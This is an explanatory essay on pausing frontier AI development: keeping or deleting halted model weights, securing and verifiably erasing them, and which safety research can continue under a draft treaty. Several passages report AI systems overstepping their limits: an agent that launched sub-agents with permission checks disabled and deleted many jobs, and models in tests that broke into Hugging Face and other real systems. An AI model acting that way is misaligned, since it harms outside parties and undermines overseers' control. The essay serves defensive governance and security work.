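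Some improvements need far less computation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed older methods, such as teaching a model to use a web browser or having it generate many answers and choose the best. Most improved results on the tests used by as much as increasing training computation more than fivefold would, and some by as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. The gains were often specific to one kind of task. Any fine-tuning the methods required typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

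In the example run, 1% takes about a day and a half and 0.01% takes about 21 minutes. The methods that need the least compute would fit within the limit of 10^23 FLOP that MIRI's draft treaty sets for further training of an existing model. Better instructions and longer thinking require no training, so a limit on training can't prevent them. A model's useful and dangerous abilities can therefore keep growing during a freeze.

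### When the finished model is the danger

Deletion matters most for a finished model that is dangerous to run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few chips in a single cluster to run. As long as the weights exist, anyone who obtains them can cause harm almost at once with equipment that is easy to hide. If every copy is gone, they would first have to train a replacement on a huge cluster for weeks or months, which gives other governments a chance to notice.

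Barnett still warns that deletion alone would not solve the problem, because other states might be unable to confirm that every copy was gone. He would rather prevent such models from being trained. That is sound advice for future models, but it doesn't help people decide what to do with one that already exists.

The main argument against deletion is that retraining repeats the costs and risks of the first run. Repeating 90% of the example run takes about 316 million chip-hours, or roughly $630 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The developer would have to take a powerful model through reinforcement learning again, the stage at which OpenAI considered its models especially likely to do damage. The starting weights or the data would probably change, so the new model would be slightly different and the developer would have to repeat the safety tests. With Astra, OpenAI avoided all this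 by keeping the weights and was ready to release the model within 25 days.

This argument is strong if the members of a joint laboratory expect to resume soon. Deletion would then mostly waste money, and a second run could be riskier than careful work on the model they already had. Automatic deletion after every halt could also make members hesitate to stop a run on an uncertain warning, because a vote to stop late in the example run would destroy 131 days of work.

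The argument is much weaker for a finished model that nobody knows how to run safely. The members would have no reason to retrain it until safety methods had improved, and by then they would probably want to train a different model with better methods. A government that meant to break the agreement might retrain it anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. But keeping the weights would not remove that danger, and if the government could get a copy, it could skip the retraining.

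## Can a kept model be secured, and can deletion be proved?

A model that nobody is using is much easier to protect than one in daily use, because it needs no network connection and few people need access to it. Several parties can also lock it so that none of them can open it alone. Locking it does not secure any copies made earlier. Deletion has the same weakness, and no known method can prove that every copy is gone.

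### Threats to a stored model

During a halt, a thief has more to gain from a frontier model's weights because rivals may not train their own. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become relatively more attractive even without a halt, as it closes other routes by, for instance, checking who its customers are and making its models harder to distil. Developers also create more places to attack as they use computers from more suppliers, some of which have weaker security.

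Model weights can leak without a break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both developers had chosen to share the weights, which is a good reason not to give researchers their own copies of a halted model.

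The custodian could also use the model secretly. It has the files, the chips and the staff, and a single team could do it without the rest of the company knowing. The August risk report describes an incident at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. If the agents had instead run a stored model and saved its answers, the company might never have noticed.

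*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's safety policy, notes that Anthropic recommends protection against insiders, including the chief executive. That would stop one rogue executive, but not a company or government that had decided as a whole to use the model, and this larger risk is the main reason for sealed retention.

If the custodian runs the model, the model itself becomes a threat, as July's break-in at Hugging Face showed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside company had set up its tests incorrectly. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them.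 The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and in these incidents the models attacked other people's systems rather than copying their own weights. But a model that can do the first may well be able to do the second. Encrypted weights can do neither, so this risk begins when someone decrypts them.

### Why nobody can undo a leak

A developer that hosts a model can monitor its use, block a customer, add a safeguard or switch the model off. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses all these powers over a copy once someone else has the weights. The new holder can alter the copy and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

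Even if the authorities catch a thief and the few people who received the weights, Barnett expects that verifying nobody had made further copies would be extremely difficult. A dangerous model that could spread between servers by itself would be worse. He cites a RAND study of countermeasures as drastic as high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and doubts that even those would certainly work.

Safety training gives little protection after a theft. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a 2023 Meta model with 70 billion weights. Doing the same to a trillion-weight model would cost more, but still a trivial amount compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to train one.

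A thief may not have to do this. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how companies protect models used internally, points out that developers keep versions without safeguards for research. It adds that they keep others fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible, to find out the worst a model could do. A model halted at the end of pre-training has never had safeguards. A custodian should therefore seal these versions first, although they are the ones safety researchers most often ask for.

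### The security that laboratories have now

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights, which are the usual standard. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a system should be able to stop. They also identified 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report.

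| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking agencies and similar institutions |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the strongest of those institutions |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3. That is one author's estimate, but it fits Anthropic's August risk report, which says that no frontier developer can currently protect its weights against the sophisticated insiders and state attackers that Anthropic's standard leaves out. The report lists ten protections, including two-person approval for any access to the weights and limits on how fast data can leave the network. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, and readers can't tell which six.

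Critics doubt that Anthropic meets even its own security standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that Anthropic promises to resist corporate spies, who must include any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. That promise is hard to keep because Anthropic rents computers from these companies, which are also its competitors.

The known break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic are worrying, though neither of the two described here reached the weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. In April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company was offering only to selected users. The contractors had access for about two weeks, and Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. Thefts may also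 have gone unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe what it would take to reach the top security level, which they define against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in closed-off "enclaves" inside a network with no outside connections, where only approved code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow any theft. At one megabyte per second, for example, two terabytes of weights would take 23 days to copy out, although a thief could shorten this by compressing them.

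Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to get there. One obstacle is hardware, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and today's commercial chips don't protect them well enough against someone with physical access. Another is vetting staff, and the standard leaves open whether private companies can do this thoroughly enough without a government's help.

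Much of this difficulty comes from using the weights every day. Nobody trains or runs a sealed model, so its custodians need neither secure chips nor a network. As long as the model stayed sealed, they could probably protect it better than any laboratory now protects its working models.

### Sealing a model step by step

The custodians first reduce the number of copies by listing every checkpoint, fine-tuned version, backup and hosted copy, deciding which to keep, and destroying the rest. OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint shows that such a list can easily miss a copy. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Even a complete list of the copies a developer knows about would omit one that an employee took home a year ago.

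They then move the chosen files to drives without a network connection in a guarded room, ideally with a second set elsewhere in case of fire. This keeps out remote hackers, but a guard could still carry a drive out in a pocket.

Encryption deals with that risk by making the files unreadable without a key, typically a random 256-bit number. A thief who gets only the drive can't run the model, but can keep the files and wait for someone to leak the key or break the cipher, so the drives still need guarding. The encryption protects nothing unless the custodians also destroy all the unencrypted originals and clear the memory of the machine that did the encrypting.

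### Splitting the key

Whoever has the key can open the model, so the custodians split it among several holders. The standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, hides the key as a point on a line. Suppose that the key is 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line

y = 7 + 4x

The key is the height of the line at x = 0. Each of three holders receives a different point on it:

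| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 11) |
| B | (2, 15) |
| C | (3, 19) |

A and C can recover the key together. They calculate the slope, (19 − 11) / (3 − 1) = 4, and follow the line back to x = 0, where its height is the key, 11 − 4 = 7. Any other pair would get the same answer, because two points fix a line. A alone has only one point, and a line through one point can reach x = 0 at any height, so A's share fits every possible key. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap round at a fixed prime, much as hours wrap round at 12, because a share in ordinary arithmetic can reveal something about the key. To require three holders, the parties use a parabola, which takes three points to fix.

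Splitting the key doesn't prevent two holders from conspiring. It also creates a new way to lose the model, since nobody can open it if two of the three holders lose their shares. The computer that makes the key and the one that later reassembles it each have the whole key for a moment, so whoever controls either computer could save a copy. The holders can use cryptographic methods to create a key jointly, or to decrypt with it, without ever assembling it in one place. But the decrypted weights are still readable on some machine, and someone has to watch that machine.

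### Records and fingerprints

The parties therefore need a record of who had access. Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people for critical operations on protected models and forbid anyone from being alone in the most sensitive areas. Cameras and access logs would provide the same oversight of a sealed model when inspectors are away. Each party should keep its own copy of the recordings, because a custodian could edit a log that only it held. Such records mostly reveal a theft after it has happened, when nobody can get the weights back, but they can still deter people who expect to be caught.

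The last step is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the encrypted file. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same string. Years later, inspectors can recalculate the fingerprint without seeing the weights, and if it matches, the file is the one that the parties sealed.

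*Unlearning at Scale* (2025), which uses fingerprints to check the files from training runs, warns that the fingerprints don't protect against an operator who controls both a file and its recorded fingerprint, because the operator could change the file and then replace the record. Each party can guard against this by writing down the fingerprint's 64 characters at the sealing and keeping the copy.

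A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the developer sealed the right model, because the developer could have put an older model or random numbers in the vault. To rule that out, inspectors would have to choose questions, then watch the developer run the model on them and encrypt the same model files. A match also doesn't show that nobody has read the file, because copying a file doesn't change it. To detect access, inspectors need cameras and tamper-evident physical seals like those used on nuclear material.

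### Destroying the file or the key

Ordinary deletion removes a file's entry from the index and leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* (2025) reports that overwriting is unreliable too. Solid-state drives move data around internally, so 4% to 75% of it may survive overwriting. Overwriting 500 gigabytes once can take 1.2 hours. At that speed, overwriting a 14-terabyte checkpoint once on one drive would take about 34 hours.

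Shredding the drives is more certain, and it costs little compared with the value of the model. But the developer has to know which drives held the files, and in a rented data centre it may not. *MemTrust* (2026), which describes a secure storage system for AI memories, calls physical deletion in a cloud nearly impossible to verify. It recommends destroying the encryption key instead. If the developer has encrypted every copy from the beginning, destroying the key makes them all unreadable almost immediately, wherever they are.

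Destroying the key works only if no one has kept an unencrypted copy or a spare key. *Beyond Algorithmic Proofs* names poor key management and data left in temporary storage as common weaknesses. Proving to other governments that a key is gone is also harder than proving that a model is gone, because a 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper.

Splitting the key can give each government that sealed a model good reason to believe that the sealed copy was later deleted, provided that nobody ever had the whole key. If opening the file requires all three shares, any holder can make it permanently unreadable by destroying its own share, without having to trust the other two. With a 2-of-3 key, two holders would have to destroy theirs. A developer's announcement that it has deleted a model can't give governments the same confidence.

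### Proving that a device is empty

In a proof of secure erasure, a device shows an inspector that it has overwritten its memory. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) developed three versions in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*. In the simplest, the inspector's computer sends enough random data to fill the device's memory. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can store all of it only by overwriting what was there. The inspector then asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and checks the answers.

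If the device cheated by keeping a fraction f of its old contents, each question would have a chance f of asking for a block it didn't have. Its chance of passing r questions would be about

(1 − f)^r

A device that had kept 5% of its contents would pass 100 questions only about 0.6% of the time.

The obvious way to cheat is to forward the random data to an accomplice's machine and fetch the answers from there. Most earlier methods prevented this by cutting the device off from every network. Bursuc and colleagues instead time the answers, because a device that consults a distant accomplice takes too long to reply. In their second version, the inspector sends only a short starting value and the device computes the data that fills its memory, so much less has to be sent.

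These methods are meant for small, cheap devices that may have malware on them. Using them on a data centre would be much harder, though sending the data need not be the problem. Replacing 1,400 terabytes, the size of a hundred full checkpoints in the earlier example, would take about 31 hours over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Finding out how much storage each device really had would be more difficult, because a drive with secret extra capacity could accept all the random data and still keep the weights.

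Bursuc and colleagues also stress that such a proof is not a tool for defeating forensic recovery, so traces could remain on the drive. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several methods and finds that one erases only a small fraction of the memory. Inspectors might do better to watch a data centre's drives being shredded.

### A copy that nobody declared

All these methods test only devices that the developer has declared, so they would miss a copy on a hidden drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, and gives several reasons why a developer that had deleted everything might be unable to prove it. Ordinary training leaves many copies behind. Even if inspectors had tamper-proof logs of the whole run, someone might reconstruct the weights from signals that leak from the hardware, such as its power use. The developer could do this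 much more easily than an outsider. Someone might also have moved a copy off-site before monitoring began.

Some of these gaps would be smaller if inspectors had been there before training started. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data cable entering or leaving a data centre. The taps would record fingerprints of all traffic, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint to check whether someone had sent out something forbidden. A demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The taps would not detect a drive in a visitor's bag, so guards would still have to search people at the door. The taps would also come too late for any model that already exists.

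Inspectors can therefore check a sealed model far better than a deleted one. They can visit the vault every year, examine the seals and recalculate the fingerprint. To confirm a deletion, they would have to show that the model was absent from every drive in the country. But inspecting the sealed copy doesn't rule out others, so a government could pass every inspection while hiding a second copy.

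The stronger argument for sealing is that it weakens the incentive to cheat. A government that suspects a rival of hiding a copy will be reluctant to delete its own, and may decide to hide one too. If the known copy is sealed instead, the members can agree to open it if anyone is caught using a hidden one, so a hidden copy gives less of an advantage. However, thieves know where to find the sealed copy. That risk may be too great for a model that a small group could use to do great harm, and deletion would at least remove the known copies.

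Securing or deleting a model does not remove the know-how for building a similar one. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that some of that know-how can pass to a rival in a brief conversation.

### Looking for a hidden copy

Inspectors who can't find a hidden copy of a model's weights may still notice someone using it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check how countries use AI chips. Three monitor the hardware, using security features inside the chips, taps on the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The hardware methods need substantial further research before they would be hard to evade.

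Baker and colleagues designed these checks for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, such as training a hidden model further or running thousands of copies of it to do research. Running one copy takes far fewer chips. A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy needs at least 25 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of a cluster that size, since its limit is 16. But engineers can often compress each weight to 4 bits with little loss of quality, and the model then fits on seven chips. To detect that, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

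*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses tying a model to approved chips, but says this would require tight security around the model's development, and possibly new hardware. It predicts that low-tech methods will be critical if countries need verification soon. Barnett and colleagues likewise give whistleblowers and espionage their highest grade for technical readiness.

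How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person who knows about a hidden copy independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 64% when 50 people know and 4% when only two know. Restarting a large training run would take many engineers, so someone would be fairly likely to report it. Keeping a copy on a drive in a safe takes one or two people, and a government would pick them for their loyalty.

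Together these methods make it risky to use a hidden copy on a large scale. If the danger is that the model will speed up AI research, large-scale use is where most of the copy's value lies. The methods do much less about a model that could help a few people attack a power grid or build a biological weapon using a single rack of chips. Other governments would have little besides their own intelligence services to check whether such a model had been deleted as promised.

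## Which safety research can continue on a halted model?

Most safety research can continue, because it either runs the model without changing the weights or changes only a spare copy, though testing has its own risks. Fine-tuning and large interpretability projects are harder cases, because they may count as training under the rules of a halt and because a method that makes a model safer can also make it more capable.

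A halt that stops safety research may never end. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, define a halt as a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk. They think reaching that point could take decades of dedicated research. Their list of about 400 open questions includes which computing power governments should monitor during the halt, and the answer will determine how much of that research anyone can do.

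### Six kinds of research

In a behavioural evaluation, researchers give the model tasks and score what it does. They only need to send prompts and read the answers, though tests of agents also need tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights, called the active weights, for each token. Running a model takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active weight for each token, so a billion tokens of testing on a model with 100 billion active weights takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

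Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make the model or its safeguards fail. Most attacks require only prompts, but some of the strongest use the weights to calculate which change to a prompt would bring the model closer to a forbidden answer. This calculation involves much of the same arithmetic as training but leaves the weights unchanged.

A model may do badly on a test because it refuses the task, is unfamiliar with the format or is hiding what it can do. Researchers can fine-tune a copy on examples of the task to bring out the ability. This is also the best way to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights, since a thief could fine-tune them too.

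Interpretability researchers need access to the numbers inside the model as it runs. They usually leave the model unchanged, but many train separate tools to make sense of those numbers.

Training a model to be safer changes its weights, and the developer means to keep the result. Researchers also train a known fault, such as cheating on coding tasks, into a copy of a model to test whether their methods can detect or remove it. They call these copies "model organisms", after the lab animals that biologists study.

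| Research | Access needed | Effect on the weights | Computation, for 100 billion active weights | Could it raise capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Prompts and answers, sometimes tools | None | 2 × 10^20 FLOP per billion tokens | Slightly, by revealing better prompts |
| Red-teaming | Prompts, and weights for some attacks | None | 2 to 6 × 10^20 per billion tokens | Rarely, but successful attacks help people misuse the model |
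| Fine-tuning to bring out abilities | Permission to train a copy | Creates a changed copy | 6 × 10^20 per billion tokens, and far more for long reinforcement learning | Yes, in the copy |
| Interpretability | The model's internal activity | Usually none, but often trains new tools | Published projects on smaller models range from about 10^21 to over 6 × 10^22 in total | Occasionally |
| Training for safety | Permission to train the model | Changes the version the developer keeps | From about 10^19 for a small project | Often |
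| Deliberately flawed models | Permission to train a copy | Creates a changed copy | As for other fine-tuning | Seldom, but the copy may be dangerous |

The simplest rule would ban any change to the halted model's weights. It would allow evaluation, red-teaming and most interpretability research, and inspectors could check compliance by comparing cryptographic hashes of the weight files. But researchers could not test what the model would do if a thief fine-tuned it, or whether a repair worked. A better rule would let researchers change copies of the model inside a secure site and require them to destroy those copies when the experiment ends.

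### What fine-tuning costs

At six operations per active weight for each token (two to run the model and four to work out the corrections), fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes

6 × 10^11 weights × 10^9 tokens = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

(The 10^11 is the 100 billion active weights.) This is 6% of the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins under MIRI's draft treaty, and 0.6% of the treaty's limit for further training of an existing model. Sixteen H100 chips, the most the treaty allows without registration, could do it in about 26 hours at 40% of their top speed.

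Memory is a tighter constraint. If the model has a trillion weights in total, holding its full checkpoint in memory takes at least 175 H100s. Engineers can save memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on, but they still need the 25 chips it takes to run the model. Either way, the work would happen in a registered data centre, where inspectors could watch it, though the treaty doesn't require their approval. If the engineers also compressed the model to 4 bits per weight, they might need only about ten chips and so avoid registration.

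Safety training can take much less compute. One Anthropic project used about 2,400 examples to bring an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released version's alignment scores. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP on a model with 100 billion active weights.

Finding the most that a frontier model can do may take much more computation than the treaty allows. The fine-tuning methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than 1% of the original training computation, but 1% of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 50 times the treaty's limit for an existing model. A determined state could ignore the treaty and do that much training, so evaluators who stayed within the limit might underestimate what that state could get from a stolen copy.

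### The computation behind Gemma Scope

Interpretability can cost more than fine-tuning. The best public example is Gemma Scope, a set of tools that Google DeepMind built for studying its small published Gemma 2 models. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These mix many concepts together, so a single number rarely means anything by itself. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or even a million. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it with two steps:

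f(x) = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f(x) + b₂

Here x is the list of activations, f(x) records how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x from the features. The function σ sets any feature below a learned threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂, the offsets b₁ and b₂ and the thresholds to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and the researchers choose λ to set the balance between them. They do not specify which features the network should learn. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), one feature responds to idioms such as "hit the nail on the head".

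Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 of these networks, or over 2,000 counting versions with different values of λ. They report using over 20% of the training computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10^22. Google DeepMind also says Gemma Scope took about 15% of the computation used to train the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. Training that model on 8 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10^22. Both figures are more than six times MIRI's monitoring threshold.

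Each network was far below it. According to Lieberum and colleagues, eight of Google's older chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds when training a network with 131,000 features. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day and roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest networks for the same model had eight times as many features and trained on twice as many tokens, so they took about 7 × 10^20 FLOP.

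Whether Gemma Scope would need approval therefore depends on whether inspectors counted it as one training run or 2,000. The treaty's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", meaning repeated training with different settings. Training the same network with several values of λ fits that description. But the definition covers only the training of an "AI", and a sparse autoencoder arguably isn't one, because it performs no task except describing another model. Unless the negotiators settled this, two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same project.

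Google DeepMind has since built a larger version for its Gemma 3 models, and reports storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion weights in total (Google DeepMind, 2025). If the tools trained on 8 billion tokens each, as most of the earlier ones did, the six-operations rule gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This estimate is very rough, partly because the set includes tools that span several layers. In a simple design, the computation for such tools grows with the square of the number of layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) brought the growth close to linear, but still trained tools covering every layer at once only for their two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion weights.

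A frontier model would take more computation to study this way. If its activation lists were twice as long as Gemma's and it had 1.5 times as many layers, a set of networks with the same numbers of features would take about three times as much, or 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers would probably want more features too, because a more capable model presumably represents more concepts.

Most projects are much smaller than Gemma Scope. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which studies similar tools mainly on a Gemma model with 4 billion weights, lists roughly 900 to 1,000 hours of computing on a single H200 chip. At 40% of the chip's top speed, that is about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. A group could do this work on a halted model of similar size without approaching the threshold.

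### Studying recordings of a sealed model

The Gemma Scope team (Lieberum et al.) saved the model's activations to disk and trained its tools on the recordings. The team calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as running the model again. The custodians of a sealed model could similarly open it for a few weeks, record its activations on a large body of text, and seal it again. Researchers could then work on the recordings for years.

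They would have to guard the recordings closely. One type of tool in the newer set, the transcoder, learns to reproduce what part of a layer does from its inputs and outputs, so someone who stole enough recordings might be able to rebuild parts of the model approximately. Stealing the recordings in bulk would be hard. At the limit of one megabyte per second in the earlier theft example, copying out 110 petabytes would take about 3,500 years. Because of the same limit, researchers would have to train their tools inside the secure site.

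Recordings can't replace the model altogether. To show that a feature causes a behaviour, researchers have to change the feature while the model is running and see whether the behaviour changes.

### What MIRI's treaty would allow

Under the draft treaty, prompting a model doesn't count as training, so evaluations and ordinary red-teaming would face no limit on computation. Training runs above the monitoring threshold could use only techniques on an approved list. A new safety technique would not be on the list yet, so researchers would have to show that it works in small runs and then ask the inspectorate to add it.

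Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the inspectorate "may authorize" exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considers safe. An exception could permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the normal outcome for a smaller one. But the inspectorate doesn't have to grant an exception, and either the United States or China can veto it. The text also doesn't mention interpretability or safety training, so both would depend on the director-general's judgement. When OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, for example, it was repairing the model rather than evaluating it. A treaty meant to allow such repairs should list them explicitly.

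The treaty's methods for checking chips could also restrict safety research. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could fit slow cables to a data centre to make large-scale training impractical. Researchers could still evaluate a halted model there, but might be unable to fine-tune it. Inspectors watching the chips could also mistake some interpretability work for fine-tuning. For example, McDougall and colleagues finished training some of their tools by passing corrections back through the whole Gemma model, although they changed only the tools.

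A separate article restricts research of any size into better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread across many sites to avoid monitoring, and better AI chips. It has no exemption for safety research. The draft leaves the inspectorate's research division to decide which restricted activities are "Controlled" and which are "Banned". Governments must monitor Controlled research and make it available for review. They must prevent Banned research, and may not fund, teach, publish or otherwise assist it. In an emergency, the director-general could move the boundary between the two categories for 30 days without waiting for the two governments.

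### Rules based on purpose or scale

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop later ones. Lotz writes that Amodei presented this new waiting period as a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, where a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance. The delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

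The wait limits research done by the new model, but apparently not research on it. Evaluators can test the model from the first day, and Anthropic can presumably use it for safety research, so the rule gives safety work a two-week head start. That is shorter than the 25 days OpenAI needed with Astra. The two weeks start when training ends, so if a halt interrupts training halfway, it is unclear whether Anthropic could use the model for capability research at once.

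OpenAI chose which training runs to pause in August partly by scale. It held back the largest and continued smaller ones, but did not say how small these were.

Developers also use small runs to find the training recipe for a large one. This did not matter much in August, because OpenAI intended to start the large run as soon as it was satisfied with its safeguards. It would matter a great deal in a halt agreed between governments, because a laboratory could spend years improving its methods on small models and then restart with a much better recipe than its rivals.

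### When one method improves both honesty and ability

Suppose researchers train a model to notice and report its own mistakes, and it becomes more honest. It may also become better at long tasks, because it catches errors before they spoil the rest of the work.

Safety research has helped to make existing models more useful before. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI published InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they had trained partly with reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its answers, a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop. On one test, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That doesn't show that the smaller model was more capable, but the technique soon helped to turn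 language models into products such as ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and half of MIRI's monitoring threshold.

Under MIRI's treaty, nobody would have to approve a run of that size. The research article could still apply, because it restricts training methods that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". The research division could classify the method as Controlled, which would let the work continue under supervision, or as Banned, which would give up the gain in honesty along with the gain in ability. Controlled seems the better choice when the gain in ability is modest. The draft also requires governments to set up secure channels for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, which would suit this case. But researchers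 may be slow to report a discovery if they expect the division to shut down their project.

Anthropic's rule depends on the researchers' aim. If they wanted to make the model more honest, they could presumably use the new frontier model to develop a method for doing so on the day its training ended. Anthropic could then apply the method to its next model, which would also become more capable. Someone who mainly wanted the added capability could describe the project as honesty research, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

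OpenAI's approach would let the work continue and let the company keep the improved model. The changes it made in August included training models to be more honest about their actions, abilities and limitations. The approach is reasonable for a company that stopped to improve its safeguards and doesn't object to more capable models, but it would leave a serious gap in a treaty meant to keep models from becoming more capable.

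Measuring a method's effect on a model's general abilities would be more reliable than asking about the method's aim. The evaluator in Anthropic's project with automated researchers already rejected any method that clearly damaged those abilities. A halt would also need a check for methods that improve them. Testers could compare general ability before and after the training, then estimate how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain. If the gain was worth a doubling of computation, and training methods normally improve threefold a year, the method would be equivalent to about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. Governments could agree to restrict methods above a certain number of months.

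This measure would be rough, because gains vary widely from task to task and a method that does little for a small model may do much more for a large one. It would still detect large effects that a rule about purposes would miss. The researchers could also publish what they learned about honesty while keeping the training recipe confidential and destroying the more capable copy.

### Testing can cause the accident

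One objection to all this research is that it requires running the model, which could do harm even during a test. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. Until then, OpenAI's monitoring had focused on internal use and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not cover every test in which a model used tools.

Bringing in outsiders adds another organisation that can make a mistake. According to an August article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a model that Meta was developing got onto the internet and hacked another company's system after an independent testing company set up the test incorrectly. Similar mistakes led to the break-ins by Claude models.

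Isolation is the most useful precaution. OpenAI now designs its research environments so that breaking into one task or service should not by itself give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. The custodians of a halted model can isolate it further, because it has no customers and needs no remote access. They can run it in a closed room with no outside connection and bring tests in on a drive.

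Testers can also increase the model's freedom in stages. They could begin by recording its activations on fixed texts, which gives it no opportunity to act, and then ask it questions without giving it any tools. Later they could let it use a command line against simulated computers, and finally give it tasks lasting many hours. Before moving to each new stage, they would need a specific question that the previous stage could not answer. For example, they would not need to give the model a web browser to find out whether it can explain how to make a pathogen.

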